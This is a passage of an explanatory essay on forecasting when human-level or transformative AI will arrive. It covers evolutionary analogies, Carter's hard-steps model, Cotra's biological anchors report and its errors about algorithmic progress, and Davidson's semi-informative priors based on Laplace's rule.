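| A few million | 370 million years ago | 1965 |
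| Hundreds of millions | 220 million years ago | 1985 |
| Several billion | About 65 million years ago | 1995 |
| 100 billion | Humans today | 2005 (forecast) |

Computer memories grew about as much each decade as nervous systems had every hundred million years, so he concluded that machines were re-evolving mind at ten million times the original speed. That figure is consistent with the table, which covers 570 million years of animals and 65 years of computers, a ratio of about nine million. For the intervals between neighbouring rows, the ratio ranges from about 6 to 16 million.

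However, this compares only size. Moravec acknowledged that matching one bit to one neuron was arbitrary, but pointed out that a different ratio wouldn't change the speed. It would change the dates. At 10,000 bits per neuron, which is not absurd because a neuron can have thousands of connections, computers would reach each row about thirty years later. Many ordinary laptops now have more than 100 billion bits of memory, but that alone doesn't make them as intelligent as people.

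Moravec expected robots to develop in roughly the same order as animals. He predicted that by 2010, robots with lizard-like minds would vacuum, dust, deliver packages and take out the rubbish, followed by robots with minds like a mouse's and then a monkey's. By 2040, he expected a freely moving machine to have human intellect.

### Theorems before housework

Machines have developed in a different order. AI has now proved major mathematical theorems, while few homes have a robot that does more than vacuum or mow the lawn. Brooks and Moravec were right that some things people do effortlessly would be harder to automate than things people find very difficult.

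The details fit less well. Brooks thought reasoning would be simple for a machine that could already sense and move, but the systems that prove theorems have no bodies. Moravec expected machines to do household chores long before they reached human-level thought. Neural networks took over image recognition well before AI could do research mathematics, so perception hasn't always been harder than reasoning.

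Robots may also lag behind for reasons that have nothing to do with evolution. People have written down an enormous amount of mathematics and prose but have recorded almost none of the muscle movements needed to fold a shirt. Trial and error is also much faster with formal proofs than with a robot, which practises in real time and breaks things. And a robot has to keep working, whereas a proof has to work only once. Moravec reported that customers rejected robots that ran perfectly for a month and then got stuck in a corner or fell down the stairs. If these explanations are right, robots should improve quickly once they have enough data and realistic simulations to practise in. If movement is hard for the reason Brooks gave, robots should still lag behind even with the data and simulations.

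### If evolution did it, can engineers?

Evolution's success might still show that human-level intelligence is achievable. Moravec argued in 1976 that birds, bats and insects showed that flight was possible before people managed it, and that animal intelligence should give engineers the same confidence. The 1903 editorial had used birds to argue that people would not fly soon.

The philosopher David Chalmers (2010) argued in *The Singularity: A Philosophical Analysis* that evolution produced human-level intelligence, and that if evolution could do it, people can too before long, unless a disaster or a deliberate decision stops them. Evolution works without foresight, so engineers who can think ahead should be much faster.

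Chalmers took "before long" to mean "within centuries". He put the chance of human-level AI before 2100 at over one half, but said he would be surprised to see it within three decades. These figures are his own judgement, because the argument doesn't yield a date. He also acknowledged that evolution might have needed enormous luck.

Shulman and Bostrom (2012), in *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?*, explain why luck is a serious problem for the argument. Human-level intelligence might evolve on most planets with life, or on only one in 10¹⁰⁰⁰. Either way, everyone who wonders about it lives on a planet where it did evolve. This is an *observation selection effect*, as when someone interviews only lottery winners and finds that everyone won, whatever the odds were. If the odds of intelligence evolving were terrible, evolution's success on Earth is no reason to think that intelligence is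 easy to find.

### Is our own existence evidence?

Philosophers disagree about what people can infer from the fact that they exist. Shulman and Bostrom illustrate the two main rules with a coin toss. If the coin lands heads, God creates ten people in numbered rooms, and if it lands tails, a thousand. You are one of them and learn that your room is among the first ten.

Under the *Self-Sampling Assumption* (SSA), you reason as if you were picked at random from the observers in your reference class, such as all humans. Heads and tails are equally likely at first. Everyone is in the first ten rooms if the coin landed heads, but only 1% of people are if it landed tails, so learning that you are in one of these rooms makes heads 100 times as likely as tails.

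Under the *Self-Indication Assumption* (SIA), your existence is also evidence for hypotheses with more observers. Tails starts out 100 times as likely as heads, because it creates 100 times as many people, and learning your room number brings the odds back to even.

Under SSA, the fact that we evolved is no evidence that intelligence evolves easily. Under SIA, it makes the easy hypothesis about 10¹⁰⁰⁰ times as likely as the hard one, which would overwhelm almost anything biologists could find. But SIA also implies that if there is any chance that the world contains infinitely many observers like us, we should be certain that it does. Many people can't accept that, so they have to look to the history of life for evidence of how easily intelligence evolves.

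### Octopuses, crows and elephants

The selection effect guarantees only that intelligence evolved among our own ancestors, not that it evolved in other lineages. Our last common ancestor with octopuses lived at least 560 million years ago and was a tiny wormlike creature with a very primitive nervous system, yet octopuses evolved memory, visual communication and tool use. Crows split from our line about 300 million years ago. Without training, a crow called Betty bent a straight wire into a hook to lift a bucket of food out of a tube. Elephants split from our line about 100 million years ago and also use tools.

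This is good evidence that getting from a simple nervous system to a clever animal doesn't take extraordinary luck. But all these animals inherited nervous systems from the same ancestor, so the luck could have come earlier. Their brains may also work in ways that can't scale up to human level, just as a chess program can't easily learn to do anything else. In a set of slides, Shulman lists three remaining possibilities: human-level intelligence may evolve fairly easily, the last step from something like a chimpanzee may be very hard, or our common ancestor may have had an unusually extensible brain.

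The fact that no other living species has reached human-level intelligence is only weak evidence that the last step is hard. Humans have wiped out many species and occupy the niche that another toolmaker would need, so the first species to reach that level may usually be the only one.

### Carter's hard steps

In 1983 the physicist Brandon Carter argued from the timing of our evolution that intelligent life is probably rare. He saw no reason why the time evolution typically needs to produce intelligence should match the time a planet stays habitable. If evolution typically needed much less time, we should have appeared early in Earth's habitable life. If it typically needs much more, most planets never produce intelligence, and the few that do usually produce it late. We appeared late, so Carter favored the second possibility.

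His model supposes that evolution had to complete *n* hard steps in order. In his later paper *Five or six step scenario for evolution?* (2007), a step is hard if it is unlikely to happen within the time available. The chance of completing all *n* steps by time *t* is roughly proportional to *t*^*n*. Among planets where all the steps happen within the habitable span *T*, the last step therefore comes on average at *nT*/(*n* + 1), which leaves *T*/(*n* + 1) before the end. The steps are spread over time like *n* points placed at random on a line, which divide it into *n* + 1 parts of equal average length.

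Hanson explains the even spacing with an analogy to lock-picking. Suppose people have an hour to pick five locks by trial and error, and the locks take 0.01, 0.1, 1, 10 and 100 hours on average. Among the few who succeed, the three hardest locks all take roughly the same time, because anyone who took longer ran out of time. Even a lock that takes a million years on average would take them about as long. We therefore can't tell from the spacing how difficult each hard step was.

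*The Timing of Evolutionary Transitions Suggests Intelligent Life is Rare* (Snyder-Beattie, Sandberg and colleagues, 2021) starts Earth's habitable span 4.2 billion years ago, when there were oceans. The brightening Sun will probably make the planet uninhabitable for complex life in about a billion years, so the habitable span, *T*, is about 5.2 billion years.

| Hard steps | Expected time left after the last one | Chance of finishing as early as we did |
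|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.6 billion years | 81% |
| 2 | 1.7 billion years | 65% |
| 4 | 1.0 billion years | 43% |
| 7 | 0.65 billion years | 22% |
| 12 | 0.4 billion years | 8% |

Four steps fit the billion years that Earth has left as a habitable planet, but we can't determine the number from one planet. Even with a single step, there is a 19% chance of finishing as late as we did. Carter originally suggested one or two steps, when scientists expected Earth to stay habitable for billions of years longer. Later estimates range from four to six, and up to twelve are statistically acceptable.

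Shulman and Bostrom infer from the model that at most one hard step has happened in the six million years since our last common ancestor with chimpanzees. If human intelligence was the last of four hard steps, the chance that any of the other three also happened in that period is only about 0.4%. But that one step could be the one AI developers most need to reproduce.

### How rare, and does it matter for AI?

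Snyder-Beattie and colleagues used the dates when life, complex cells, sexual reproduction and intelligence arose to estimate how long each transition would typically take. They first assumed that each could take anywhere between roughly the doubling time of bacteria and 10 billion billion years, with equal probability for each tenfold range. When they left out sexual reproduction, this assumption gave a 27% probability that intelligent life had at least a 1% chance of evolving during Earth's lifetime. Taking the dates into account lowered that probability to 0.2%.

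The dates are good evidence against very quick transitions, but we can't use them to distinguish slow transitions from extremely slow ones. The estimated rarity of intelligence therefore depends heavily on the longest transition time the researchers allow, which they admit is arbitrary. They also found that adopting the self-indication assumption (SIA) would reverse the result.

Even if intelligent life is rare, that may not matter much for AI. The unlikely step could have been the origin of life or of complex cells, neither of which engineers need to reproduce. Carter's candidates were the genetic code and a final breakthrough in brain development. *Algorithmic bottlenecks in evolution* (2026) examines a similar pair, the genetic code and symbolic language. Of these candidates, only the brain breakthrough and symbolic language would suggest that AI is hard to build.

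### Waiting for oxygen

*A reassessment of the "hard-steps" model for the evolution of intelligent life* (Mills, Macalady and colleagues, 2024) argues that there may have been no hard steps. Geologists can suggest several reasons why our arrival was delayed, though Carter saw no particular reason why it should have been. The paper estimates that people need at least 53% to 59% of today's oxygen level to live somewhere permanently. The atmosphere reliably reached that level only about 400 million years ago, so humans could not have lived on Earth for the first 91% of its history. Complex cells and animals also need oxygen, and probably could not have evolved before about 2.2 billion years ago.

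They also question whether a step that seems to have happened only once must be improbable. Biologists long thought that complex cells had acquired photosynthesis from bacteria only once, over a billion years ago. Then they recognised that an amoeba called *Paulinella* had done so separately, about 100 million years ago. Only three such species are known, and if they had lived and died out a billion years earlier, nobody would know about them. The first lineage to take a step may also prevent others from taking it.

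Mills and colleagues don't claim to have refuted Carter, and their account requires the rise of oxygen to have been likely. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues had already tested a version in which two transitions couldn't happen until oxygen rose. They still found a probability of more than 60% that transition rates gave intelligent life less than a one in a trillion chance of evolving, although this again depends on their starting assumption. In *Life Without Hard Steps?*, Hanson replies that a model with roughly three to nine hard steps explains most of the facts reasonably well, and that fewer would be enough if part of the time was spent waiting for suitable conditions. A mixture of waiting and luck seems a more plausible explanation for evolution's slowness than either alone.

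To the extent that Mills and colleagues are right, the time evolution took to produce intelligence reflects the chemistry of the air more than the difficulty of building intelligence. That would weaken both Brooks's inference and Carter's. Engineers building AI would not face the same delay, because their work doesn't depend on rising oxygen levels.

### From apes to humans

The last six million years of evolution, less than 1% of the history of animals, probably matter most for AI because they produced the kind of intelligence developers want. A human brain has about three times as many neurons as a chimpanzee's, yet only humans build cities and spacecraft. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky argues that selection had been improving brains all along, so a fairly small further improvement must have brought an enormous jump in ability. He thinks AI's abilities could jump in the same way.

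Paul Christiano replies that selection did little to improve our ancestors' ability to produce technology until they could learn enough from one another, because being slightly better at it gained them little before then. Once the ability became more useful, selection shifted toward it and progress was rapid. Developers have been trying to make AI useful from the start, so he expects them to find the easy improvements along the way and make smoother progress.

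Culture clearly accounts for much of the gap. *Homo sapiens* lived for nearly 300,000 years before farming, and brains are very unlikely to have changed as much since farming began as human life has. But chimpanzees raised by people don't learn to talk or do engineering, so some difference in the brain must have made human culture possible. William Calvin argues in Scientific American's *The Emergence of Intelligence* that this difference was a specialisation such as language, and that a bigger brain alone would not have been enough.

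These explanations are compatible. A small change in the brain could have made cumulative culture possible, and culture could then have produced the rest of the difference between humans and other apes. If so, Yudkowsky is right that a small change can have huge consequences, but those consequences took a very long time to appear. Language models learn from human culture from the beginning, so they already have much of what apes lacked. A similar jump might come if AI systems began accumulating knowledge among themselves much faster than people can. So far, METR's time horizons have grown at a fast and rising rate without a sudden leap, which fits Christiano's view better but doesn't rule out a threshold that AI has yet to reach.

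## What happened when evolution was converted into an amount of computation?

Comparing evolution with engineering in years ignores how much work each does in a year. Ajeya Cotra, then at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, compared them by computation instead in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (2020). She wanted to forecast *transformative AI* (TAI), meaning AI that would make the world economy grow about ten times as fast as it does now. TAI is defined by its effects, unlike AGI, which is defined by its abilities.

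She measured computation in *FLOP*, or floating-point operations, each of which is a single piece of arithmetic such as multiplying two numbers. She estimated how many FLOP it would take to train a transformative AI with the methods of 2020, then asked when somebody could afford that many. Epoch AI explains in a guide to the report that this approach treats computation as a key bottleneck in AI progress.

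Nobody knew how many FLOP it would take to train a transformative AI, so Cotra started from several biological quantities, or "anchors". One was a human lifetime. If a brain does the equivalent of 10¹⁵ FLOP a second, it does 10²⁴ in its first billion seconds, or about 32 years. Machines need far more training than people do, so she raised the figure to about 10²⁷. She gave this anchor a weight of only 5%, partly because companies could already afford nearly that much computation and had not built a transformative AI.

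Most of the weight, 65%, went to the idea of training a network that does about ten times as much computation per second as the brain, in the way that developers trained networks in 2020:

training FLOP = *F* × *H* × 1,700 × *P*^0.8

Here *F* is the number of FLOP the network performs per second of experience, about 10¹⁶, and *P* is the number of adjustable values in it, about 3 × 10¹⁴, close to the number of connections in a human brain. *H* is how many seconds of experience it takes to tell whether one version of the network works better than another. Training takes about 10³¹ FLOP if *H* is one second and roughly 10³⁸ if it is a year. Cotra thought *H* might have to be long because natural selection took whole generations to act on each change in how well animals learned.

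She gave 10% to an anchor based on the size of the human genome, 10% to evolution, and the last 10% to the possibility that even evolution's total computation would not be enough. Scott Alexander's review of the report, *Biological Anchors* on Astral Codex Ten, gives the combined forecast as a 10% chance of transformative AI by 2031, 50% by 2052 and almost 80% by 2100.

### The evolution anchor

The evolution anchor is an estimate of all the computation that nervous systems performed from the first animals with neurons to modern humans. Cotra calculated it by multiplying three rough numbers.

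| Quantity | Estimate |
|---|---|
| Time since the first nervous systems | 600 million to 1 billion years, or about 10¹⁶ seconds |
| Animals alive at any one time | 10²¹ |
| FLOP per second for each animal | 10⁴ |
| Total | 10⁴¹ FLOP |

The typical animal in this calculation is a nematode, a tiny worm. Between 10²⁰ and 10²² nematodes are alive today, and the best-studied species has about 7,500 connections between its neurons. Seven billion human brains do nearly as much computation as all these worms, but humans did not exist for most of evolutionary history. Cotra's total is 10⁴¹, although *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, Alexander's 2026 retrospective on Astral Codex Ten, gives it as 10⁴⁵.

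Cotra's total counts only nervous systems. She noted that it leaves out the evolution of the cells that came before neurons, and that simulating the DNA of the smallest ancestors might take more computation than simulating their few neurons. Nuño Sempere objects in *A concern about the "evolutionary anchor" of Ajeya Cotra's report* (2022) that it also leaves out the environment. A language model can learn from stored text, but a program that repeated evolution would have to simulate enough of the world to test its animals. The total also covers only one run of evolution, in which intelligence appeared. If that took great luck, as Shulman and Bostrom warned it might have, engineers who copied the process might need many runs.

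Engineers could also use far less computation than evolution did. Animal populations depended on how much food their habitats provided, so they were probably far larger than evolution needed. Animals often survived by chance, whereas engineers can test directly for the abilities they want. Cotra assumed that these reductions and the estimate's omissions roughly cancelled out, and allowed for errors of many powers of ten. She thought there was about a 90% chance that the amount of computation evolution used, or less, would be enough, so the anchor served mainly as an upper bound.

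One of her reasons was how well AI already worked. At 10²⁵ FLOP a second, evolution did as much computation in about a hundredth of a second as it took to train GPT-3, the most advanced language model of 2020. Cotra made a similar comparison for AlphaStar, which plays the video game StarCraft. If engineers needed as much computation as evolution did, AlphaStar should have been no more capable than the earliest jellyfish-like animals.

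### How geological time became decades

*Effective compute* is training computation multiplied by the gains from better algorithms. If a new algorithm reaches the same ability with half the computation, effective compute doubles without any new chips. When it grows by a factor of *g* every year, the wait is

years = log₁₀(FLOP needed / FLOP available) / log₁₀ *g*

Training GPT-3 took about 10²³ FLOP, which is 18 orders of magnitude less than the figure of 10⁴¹ for evolution. According to Astral Codex Ten, Cotra expected effective compute to grow about 3.6-fold a year, but it grew about 10.7-fold. The table applies both rates, starting from 2020.

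| Anchor | FLOP needed | Year reached at 3.6-fold growth | Year reached at 10.7-fold growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human lifetime | 10²⁷ | 2027 | 2024 |
| Brain-sized network, *H* of one second | 10³¹ | 2034 | 2028 |
| Brain-sized network, *H* of one year | 10³⁸ | 2047 | 2035 |
| Evolution | 10⁴¹ | 2052 | 2037 |

Hundreds of millions of years of evolution thus become about 32 years of engineering at the slower rate and about 17 at the faster one. The forecast in the 1903 editorial was nature's time multiplied by a fixed factor, so doubling nature's time would have doubled the forecast. In Cotra's method, doubling evolution's time adds only about half a year at the slower rate and less than four months at the faster one. Using the misprinted figure of 10⁴⁵, which is ten thousand times too high, would add only seven years at the slower rate and four at the faster one.

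These dates assume that growth stays constant, which is unlikely. If spending on the largest training run grew 2.5-fold every year, a run that cost a million dollars in 2020 would cost nearly six trillion by 2037. Cotra expected growth to slow as spending neared its limits, which is why her median was as late as 2052 even though most of her anchors were far below the evolution anchor. At the faster rate, effective compute passed the lifetime anchor of 10²⁷ around 2024 without transforming the economy, so that anchor now looks too low.

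### Why the median came out too late

Cotra's median forecast of 2052 for transformative AI now looks too late, though nobody can score it until transformative AI arrives or that year passes. Astral Codex Ten puts most current forecasts of AGI between the late 2020s and the 2040s, and Cotra herself had moved her median to 2040 by 2022. Her assumptions about growth are easier to check. In 2025 John Crox used Epoch AI's data to grade a later model by Tom Davidson, and Alexander's retrospective applies the results to Cotra's assumptions.

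She was close on how much companies would spend and how quickly computing would get cheaper. She did not allow for companies training their models for longer, but that omission made only a small difference. Her big mistake was expecting algorithms to become about 30% more efficient each year, when the actual figure was nearer 200%, a threefold gain. That mistake alone accounts for about thirteen of the fifteen years between the two dates for evolution in the table.

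Cotra had warned that she spent less time on algorithms than on any other main part of the model. Her main source was a study by Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown of OpenAI, who found that matching AlexNet, an image-recognition network from 2012, took 44 times less computation by 2019, an improvement of roughly 70% a year. She used a lower rate because researchers could aim directly at an image benchmark but not at transformative AI.

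The same study, OpenAI's *AI and efficiency*, also reports much faster rates. The computation needed for one translation task fell 61-fold in three years, or about fourfold a year, and the computation needed to reach a given level of play in Go fell eightfold in one year. Rates measured over short intervals tend to be high, so Cotra had a good reason to prefer the seven-year record. But matching AlexNet was an easy task by 2019, and Alexander argues that researchers had already found most of the big savings on it, while far more remained to be found at the frontier.

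A researcher replying to Yudkowsky in *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs* argues instead that Cotra's report went wrong mainly by not allowing for AI speeding up its own development. Davidson added this feedback to his model in 2023, which moved the median from 2053 to 2043. Alexander answers that the feedback had barely begun by early 2026, so it can't explain why progress before then was faster than expected. He seems to be right about the past, but the omission matters more now that METR has found that progress at Anthropic is twice as fast as before. Zvi Mowshowitz quotes Cotra, who now works at METR, as saying that Anthropic appears to have crossed its own threshold for "dramatic acceleration".

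Crox's updated version of Davidson's model gives a date of about 2030, but faster growth explains only about half of the change in date. Crox also lowered the estimate of the computation needed from 10³⁶ to 2 × 10³² FLOP, because he judged that the AI systems of 2024 could already automate about 2.5% of AI research tasks. He based the new estimate on what recent systems could do and how much computation they used, rather than on biology.

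### How fast are algorithms improving now?

Even the corrected rate is uncertain. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* lists three estimates of about three- to fourfold a year. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, estimates 16- to 60-fold a year for models released between 2023 and 2025. It measures how much less computation developers need to match an ability that an earlier model already had. The computation needed to reach a new ability for the first time may be falling much more slowly.

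The date depends heavily on the assumed rate of algorithmic progress. If physical computation grows 3.6-fold a year, as Epoch AI's data suggest, and algorithms improve threefold a year, evolution's total comes within reach in 2037, or in 2030 if algorithms improve sixteenfold a year.

According to IT之家's *Anthropic 称今年多数 Claude 模型训练算力低于 10²⁶ FLOPs*, a Chinese news report, Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish attributes much of the recent growth in AI's abilities to better algorithms, not just extra computation. Most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026 took less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train, at most a thousand times as much as GPT-3. If effective compute grew 10.7-fold a year, it would have increased about five-million-fold between GPT-3 and late 2026. For one of these models to keep up with that trend, better algorithms would have had to contribute a factor of at least 5,000.

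*Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, by Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan (2026), compares models after *pretraining*, the stage in which they learn to predict text. The figures here come from IT之家's report on the article, *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet predicted text almost equally well, but their scores on an index of capabilities rose from 130 to 133 and then 140. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 predicted text better than its o3 model but scored 137 against o3's 149. Kaplan attributes such gaps to reinforcement learning, a later stage in which models practise tasks and receive rewards. Because that stage also uses computation, the low computation totals for whole models are better evidence than these gaps that algorithms made the difference.

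Researchers still need computation for the experiments that lead to better algorithms. McCandlish expects AI to take over more of this research, and IT之家 reports that he thinks progress could then keep speeding up even if training runs hardly grow.

### Are evolution's costs relevant to engineers?

Eliezer Yudkowsky argued in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* that estimates of evolution's computation are not a reliable guide to when AI will arrive, because the computation an AI needs depends on how much its builders know. A forecaster would have to predict the growth of computing, the growth of that knowledge, and how much computing is enough at each level of knowledge. Only the growth of computing has followed a steady curve, and a bad guess about either of the other two ruins the forecast.

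Yudkowsky's example is Hans Moravec, who estimated in a 1988 book that the brain performs ten trillion operations a second. Moravec expected supercomputers to match that speed by about 2010 and forecast human-level AI for around the same time. Supercomputers reached it in 2008, but human-level AI did not follow. Yudkowsky also thinks brains are wasteful. They use about half a million times as much energy as physics requires for their computation, and neurons are so slow that a brain has to perform an enormous number of operations at once. A skilled builder with fast chips could therefore manage with fewer operations.

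Cotra had some evidence that the resources nature uses are a useful guide to what human inventions need. Paul Christiano had briefly compared human inventions with their natural counterparts and found that the inventions typically used 10 to 1,000 times as much energy and cost 1,000 to 100,000 times as much to make. If AI falls within a similar range, the estimate is off by only a few powers of ten, or a few years of growth. But the comparison covers few cases, and even the researcher who defended the report in *Contradict my take on OpenPhil’s past AI beliefs* calls the support for it small and fragile.

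Events have partly supported Yudkowsky. Cotra's largest error concerned the growth of knowledge, and he was probably right that AGI would arrive before the 2050s. But he also expected a new approach to AI that nobody could treat as a gain in efficiency, and Astral Codex Ten finds that none had appeared by 2026. Progress has been smooth enough to measure as a multiple of computation, as Cotra assumed.

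The blogger nostalgebraist objected that the whole report rested on the assumption that Moore's law would continue. If computing keeps getting cheaper for long enough, people will eventually be able to afford any amount, even enough to repeat evolution. He briefly added that the forecast for algorithms depended on a single paper about image recognition. Alexander concludes that nostalgebraist chose the wrong trend, since Moore's law has mattered little so far, but was right that the result depended on one or two numbers. Alexander also reports that dropping every anchor except a brain-sized network with *H* of hours to days barely changes the forecast, because the high and low anchors cancel out.

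Marius Hobbhahn of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research pointed out that Cotra used single values for the rates of progress, which made her forecast too confident. She gave less than a 10% chance to dates as early as the present median. If she had let algorithms improve by 30% to 200% a year, the evolution anchor's date would have ranged from 2052 at the slowest rate to 2040 at the fastest. Her hundredfold uncertainty about the number of worms changes that date by less than four years.

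## What base rate fits a technology that has never been built?

Cotra's forecast depended on estimates of how much computation a transformative AI would take and how quickly algorithms would improve, and her estimate for algorithms was badly off. A forecaster who considers only how long people have tried to build AGI needs neither estimate. The simplest base rate, successes divided by years of trying, does not work here because it is zero for anything that has not been built. After seventy years without success, it would imply that AGI can never happen, just as it would have ruled out the aeroplane before 1903.

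### Laplace's rule

The French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace asked how likely the sun is to rise tomorrow if you know only that it has risen on each of the past *N* days. He assumed that the sun has some fixed but unknown chance of rising each day, and that before the first sunrise every value of that chance is equally likely. Under these assumptions, the chance that it rises tomorrow is (*N* + 1)/(*N* + 2). After three sunrises, the chance of a fourth is 4/5.

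Laplace's rule of succession is the same as adding one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to the record and then taking the share of successes. The imaginary success, called a *virtual success*, keeps the estimate above zero when every real attempt has failed. After *n* failures in a row, the chance that the next attempt succeeds is 1/(*n* + 2).

By the end of 2020, people had been trying to build AGI for 64 years, counting from the Dartmouth project of 1956. Laplace's rule gives a 1 in 66 chance of success in 2021. The chance of failing every year from 2021 through 2036 is 65/66 × 66/67 × … × 80/81. This product simplifies to 65/81, so the chance of AGI by the end of 2036 is 16/81, or about 20%.

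The astrophysicist J. Richard Gott reached almost the same rule by assuming that we observe a process at a random point in its duration. By 2020, the search for AGI had lasted 64 years. If it ends within 16 years of that date, it will have lasted at most 80 years, so at least 80% of it was already over in 2020. On Gott's assumption, the chance of that is 20%.

Both rules use only how long something has lasted. In *Report on Semi-Informative Priors*, Davidson imagines someone who sees a month-old building and guesses that it will stand for about another month, which is silly because most buildings last for decades. Laplace's rule leads to a similar mistake about AGI. In 1956 it would have given a 50% chance of AGI within a year and 91% within ten years. Even the very optimistic Dartmouth researchers promised only a significant advance.

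### Davidson's version

In *Semi-Informative Priors Over AI Timelines* (2021), Davidson corrects this by allowing more virtual failures. A *prior* is a probability someone assigns before looking at the detailed evidence. Davidson calls his "semi-informative" because it uses a little general knowledge about how long research takes. He imagines a person who went into isolation in 1956 and has since heard only how many people work on AI, how much computation they use and whether they have built AGI. His definition of AGI also requires the software to cost no more than a human doing the same work.

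The *first-trial probability* is the chance of success that this person would have given to the first unit of effort, such as the first year. With one virtual success and *b* virtual failures, it equals 1/(*b* + 1), so *b* = 1/(first-trial probability) − 1. After *n* failures, the chance of success in the next *m* trials is

*m* / (*n* + *m* + *b*)

Laplace's rule is the case where *b* is 1, and it gives a 20% chance of AGI between the end of 2020 and the end of 2036. If the first-trial probability is 1/300 instead, *b* is 299 and the chance falls to 16/(64 + 16 + 299), or about 4%.

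The number of virtual successes controls how quickly failures lower the estimate. Suppose the first-trial probability is 1/100 and a hundred years of work fail. With one virtual success, the chance of success in the following year falls to 1/200. With ten, it falls only to 1/110, and with 0.1, it falls to 1/1,100. Davidson mostly uses one because he finds the resulting change most reasonable.

### When should the count begin?

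Counting from 10,000 years ago instead of 1956 reduces Laplace's 20% to 16/(10,000 + 16 + 1), or about 0.16%. The only change is the number of years counted as failures. With a first-trial probability of 1/300, the answer is still about 0.16%, because 299 virtual failures add little to 10,000 real ones.

Davidson looks for a *start date of counting* such that failures before it reveal little about the chance of success afterwards. He mainly uses 1956 because that is when a research field with AGI as one of its aims began. Other dates are defensible, and they give these chances of AGI by 2036:

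| Start date | Reason for starting then | First-trial probability 1/50 | First-trial probability 1/300 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2000 | Computing power like a brain's became affordable | 19% | 4.8% |
| 1956 | AI research began | 12% | 4.2% |
| 1650 | Philosophers had begun trying to represent thought in symbols | 3.7% | 2.3% |
| 5000 BCE | People have always tried to automate their work | 0.23% | 0.22% |

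The last row treats a Bronze Age year as just as good an attempt at AGI as a modern year. Davidson corrects this by weighting each year so that the average year between 1956 and 2020 counts as one trial. If he weights years by world population, much as person-years do, the nearly 7,000 years before 1956 count as 168 trials. Weighting them by economic growth gives 220 trials, and weighting them by growth in French income per head, his proxy for technological progress, gives 139.

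With a first-trial probability of 1/300, the chance of AGI by 2036 is about 3% if ancient years count for less than modern ones, compared with 0.22% if all years count equally. So a forecaster who includes all of history but gives ancient years less weight should arrive at only a slightly lower probability than a forecaster who starts in 1956 would.

### Where 1/300 comes from

Davidson chose the first-trial probability by comparing AGI with several reference classes. He gave most weight to ambitious but feasible goals that serious research fields have pursued. His supplement *Don't rule out AGI in the first 100 years of trying* lists successes such as the periodic table (1789 to 1871) and the progress from the first aeroplanes to the Moon landing. The listed successes took 78 years on average, which suggests a first-trial probability between 1/100 and 1/50.

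He lowered this to 1/300, partly because AGI may be harder than anything on the list and partly because the list leaves out failures. He divided by three for the missing failures alone. At 1/300, a field has a 25% chance of success in its first century.

The division by three is a guess, and some of the list's entries were not yet goals at the start dates it gives them. It dates the standard model of particle physics from 1895, before physicists knew about electrons, so nobody was trying to develop it then. AI researchers named their goal in advance, and according to the supplement, such goals may succeed less often than open-ended exploration.

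Another reference class is technologies that transformed work and society. Davidson counts two, farming and industry, in about 10,000 years. As with the jumps in economic growth, the base rate depends heavily on how one measures time. Counting in calendar years gives a 2% chance per century. Davidson also assumes that such changes are more likely in years with more technological progress, which gives an upper limit of about 1/130 a year for AGI, because AGI can't be more likely than a transformative technology of any kind. At a steady 1/130 a year, the chance per century would be about 54%.

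*The next technological revolution could come this century* makes the stronger assumption that the waits between revolutions shrink by the same factor each time. It acknowledges that two past revolutions are too few to judge, even by eye, whether this is true. The predicted date also depends heavily on when the first wait began. If it began with *Homo sapiens* 300,000 years ago, the wait for farming was about 24 times as long as the wait from farming to industry, and the next revolution is due around 2280. If it began with stone tools 3.4 million years ago, the next revolution was due around 1840.

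Davidson also considered mathematical conjectures. Mathematicians had resolved about one in 170 of them each year, but he gave this class the least weight because proving a theorem may have little in common with building AGI. AI has since begun proving famous conjectures, so the old rate is no longer a good guide even to mathematics.

His last class was the other ambitious technologies that researchers were pursuing in 2020. If there were ten of them and each had a 1/100 chance of arriving each year, about one would arrive every decade, which is more than he expected. He therefore took 1/100 as a rough upper limit and settled on a range from 1/1,000 to 1/100.

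### Counting researchers and computation

The 4% forecast assumes that AI research grows as fast as a typical field. Davidson found that the number of AI papers had grown by about 11% a year, while the number of American researchers in all fields had grown by 4.3%. So he also defined a trial as a 1% increase in the total researcher-years spent on AI so far. He used a percentage because he was unsure of even the order of magnitude of effort needed. Under this definition, going from 1,000 researcher-years to 2,000 is as likely to produce AGI as going from a million to two million.

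A field growing at 11% completes about two and a half times as many of these trials each year as one growing at 4.3%, so each calendar year of AI research counts as roughly two and a half ordinary years. The 64 years of failure become 160, the 16 years ahead become 40, and the chance of AGI by 2036 rises to 40/(160 + 40 + 299), or 8%. Faster growth also adds to the past failures, so the chance only doubles.

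In a third version, a trial is a 1% increase in the computation used for the largest training run. Davidson expected computation to become about a hundred times cheaper by 2036 and spending on the largest run to reach between $100 million and $100 billion, which gives a central estimate of 15%. About half the weight behind that estimate is on starting the count of trials late, when a training run first used as much computation as a brain does in two weeks. Few trials had failed since then, so the failures did little to lower the estimate. The calculation also partly uses Cotra's figure for evolution and her projections of computing prices and spending, so it isn't fully independent of her forecast.

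Davidson gave 30% of the weight each to calendar years, researcher-years and computation, and the remaining 10% to the possibility that AGI can never be built. He then shifted weight away from versions under which AGI would probably have arrived before 2020. The result is an 8% chance of AGI by 2036, with a range of 1% to 18%. The 1% figure uses a first-trial probability of 1/1,000 and gives no weight to computation, while the 18% figure uses 1/100, mostly late start dates and rapid growth in spending.

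Cold Takes' *Forecasting transformative AI* quotes Davidson's central estimates as 13% by 2060 and 20% by 2100. It concludes that AI has a short history and fast-growing investment, so nobody should be too surprised if transformative AI comes soon. The numbers support that modest conclusion and weaken the argument that AGI must be far off because people have failed to build it for so long. If the chance of success in the first year was 1/300, 64 years of failure lower the chance for the next year only to 1/364. A forecaster who gives AGI a 1% chance by 2036 must have thought it extremely hard from the start, or have evidence that Davidson's method leaves out.

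### Would the method have worked before?

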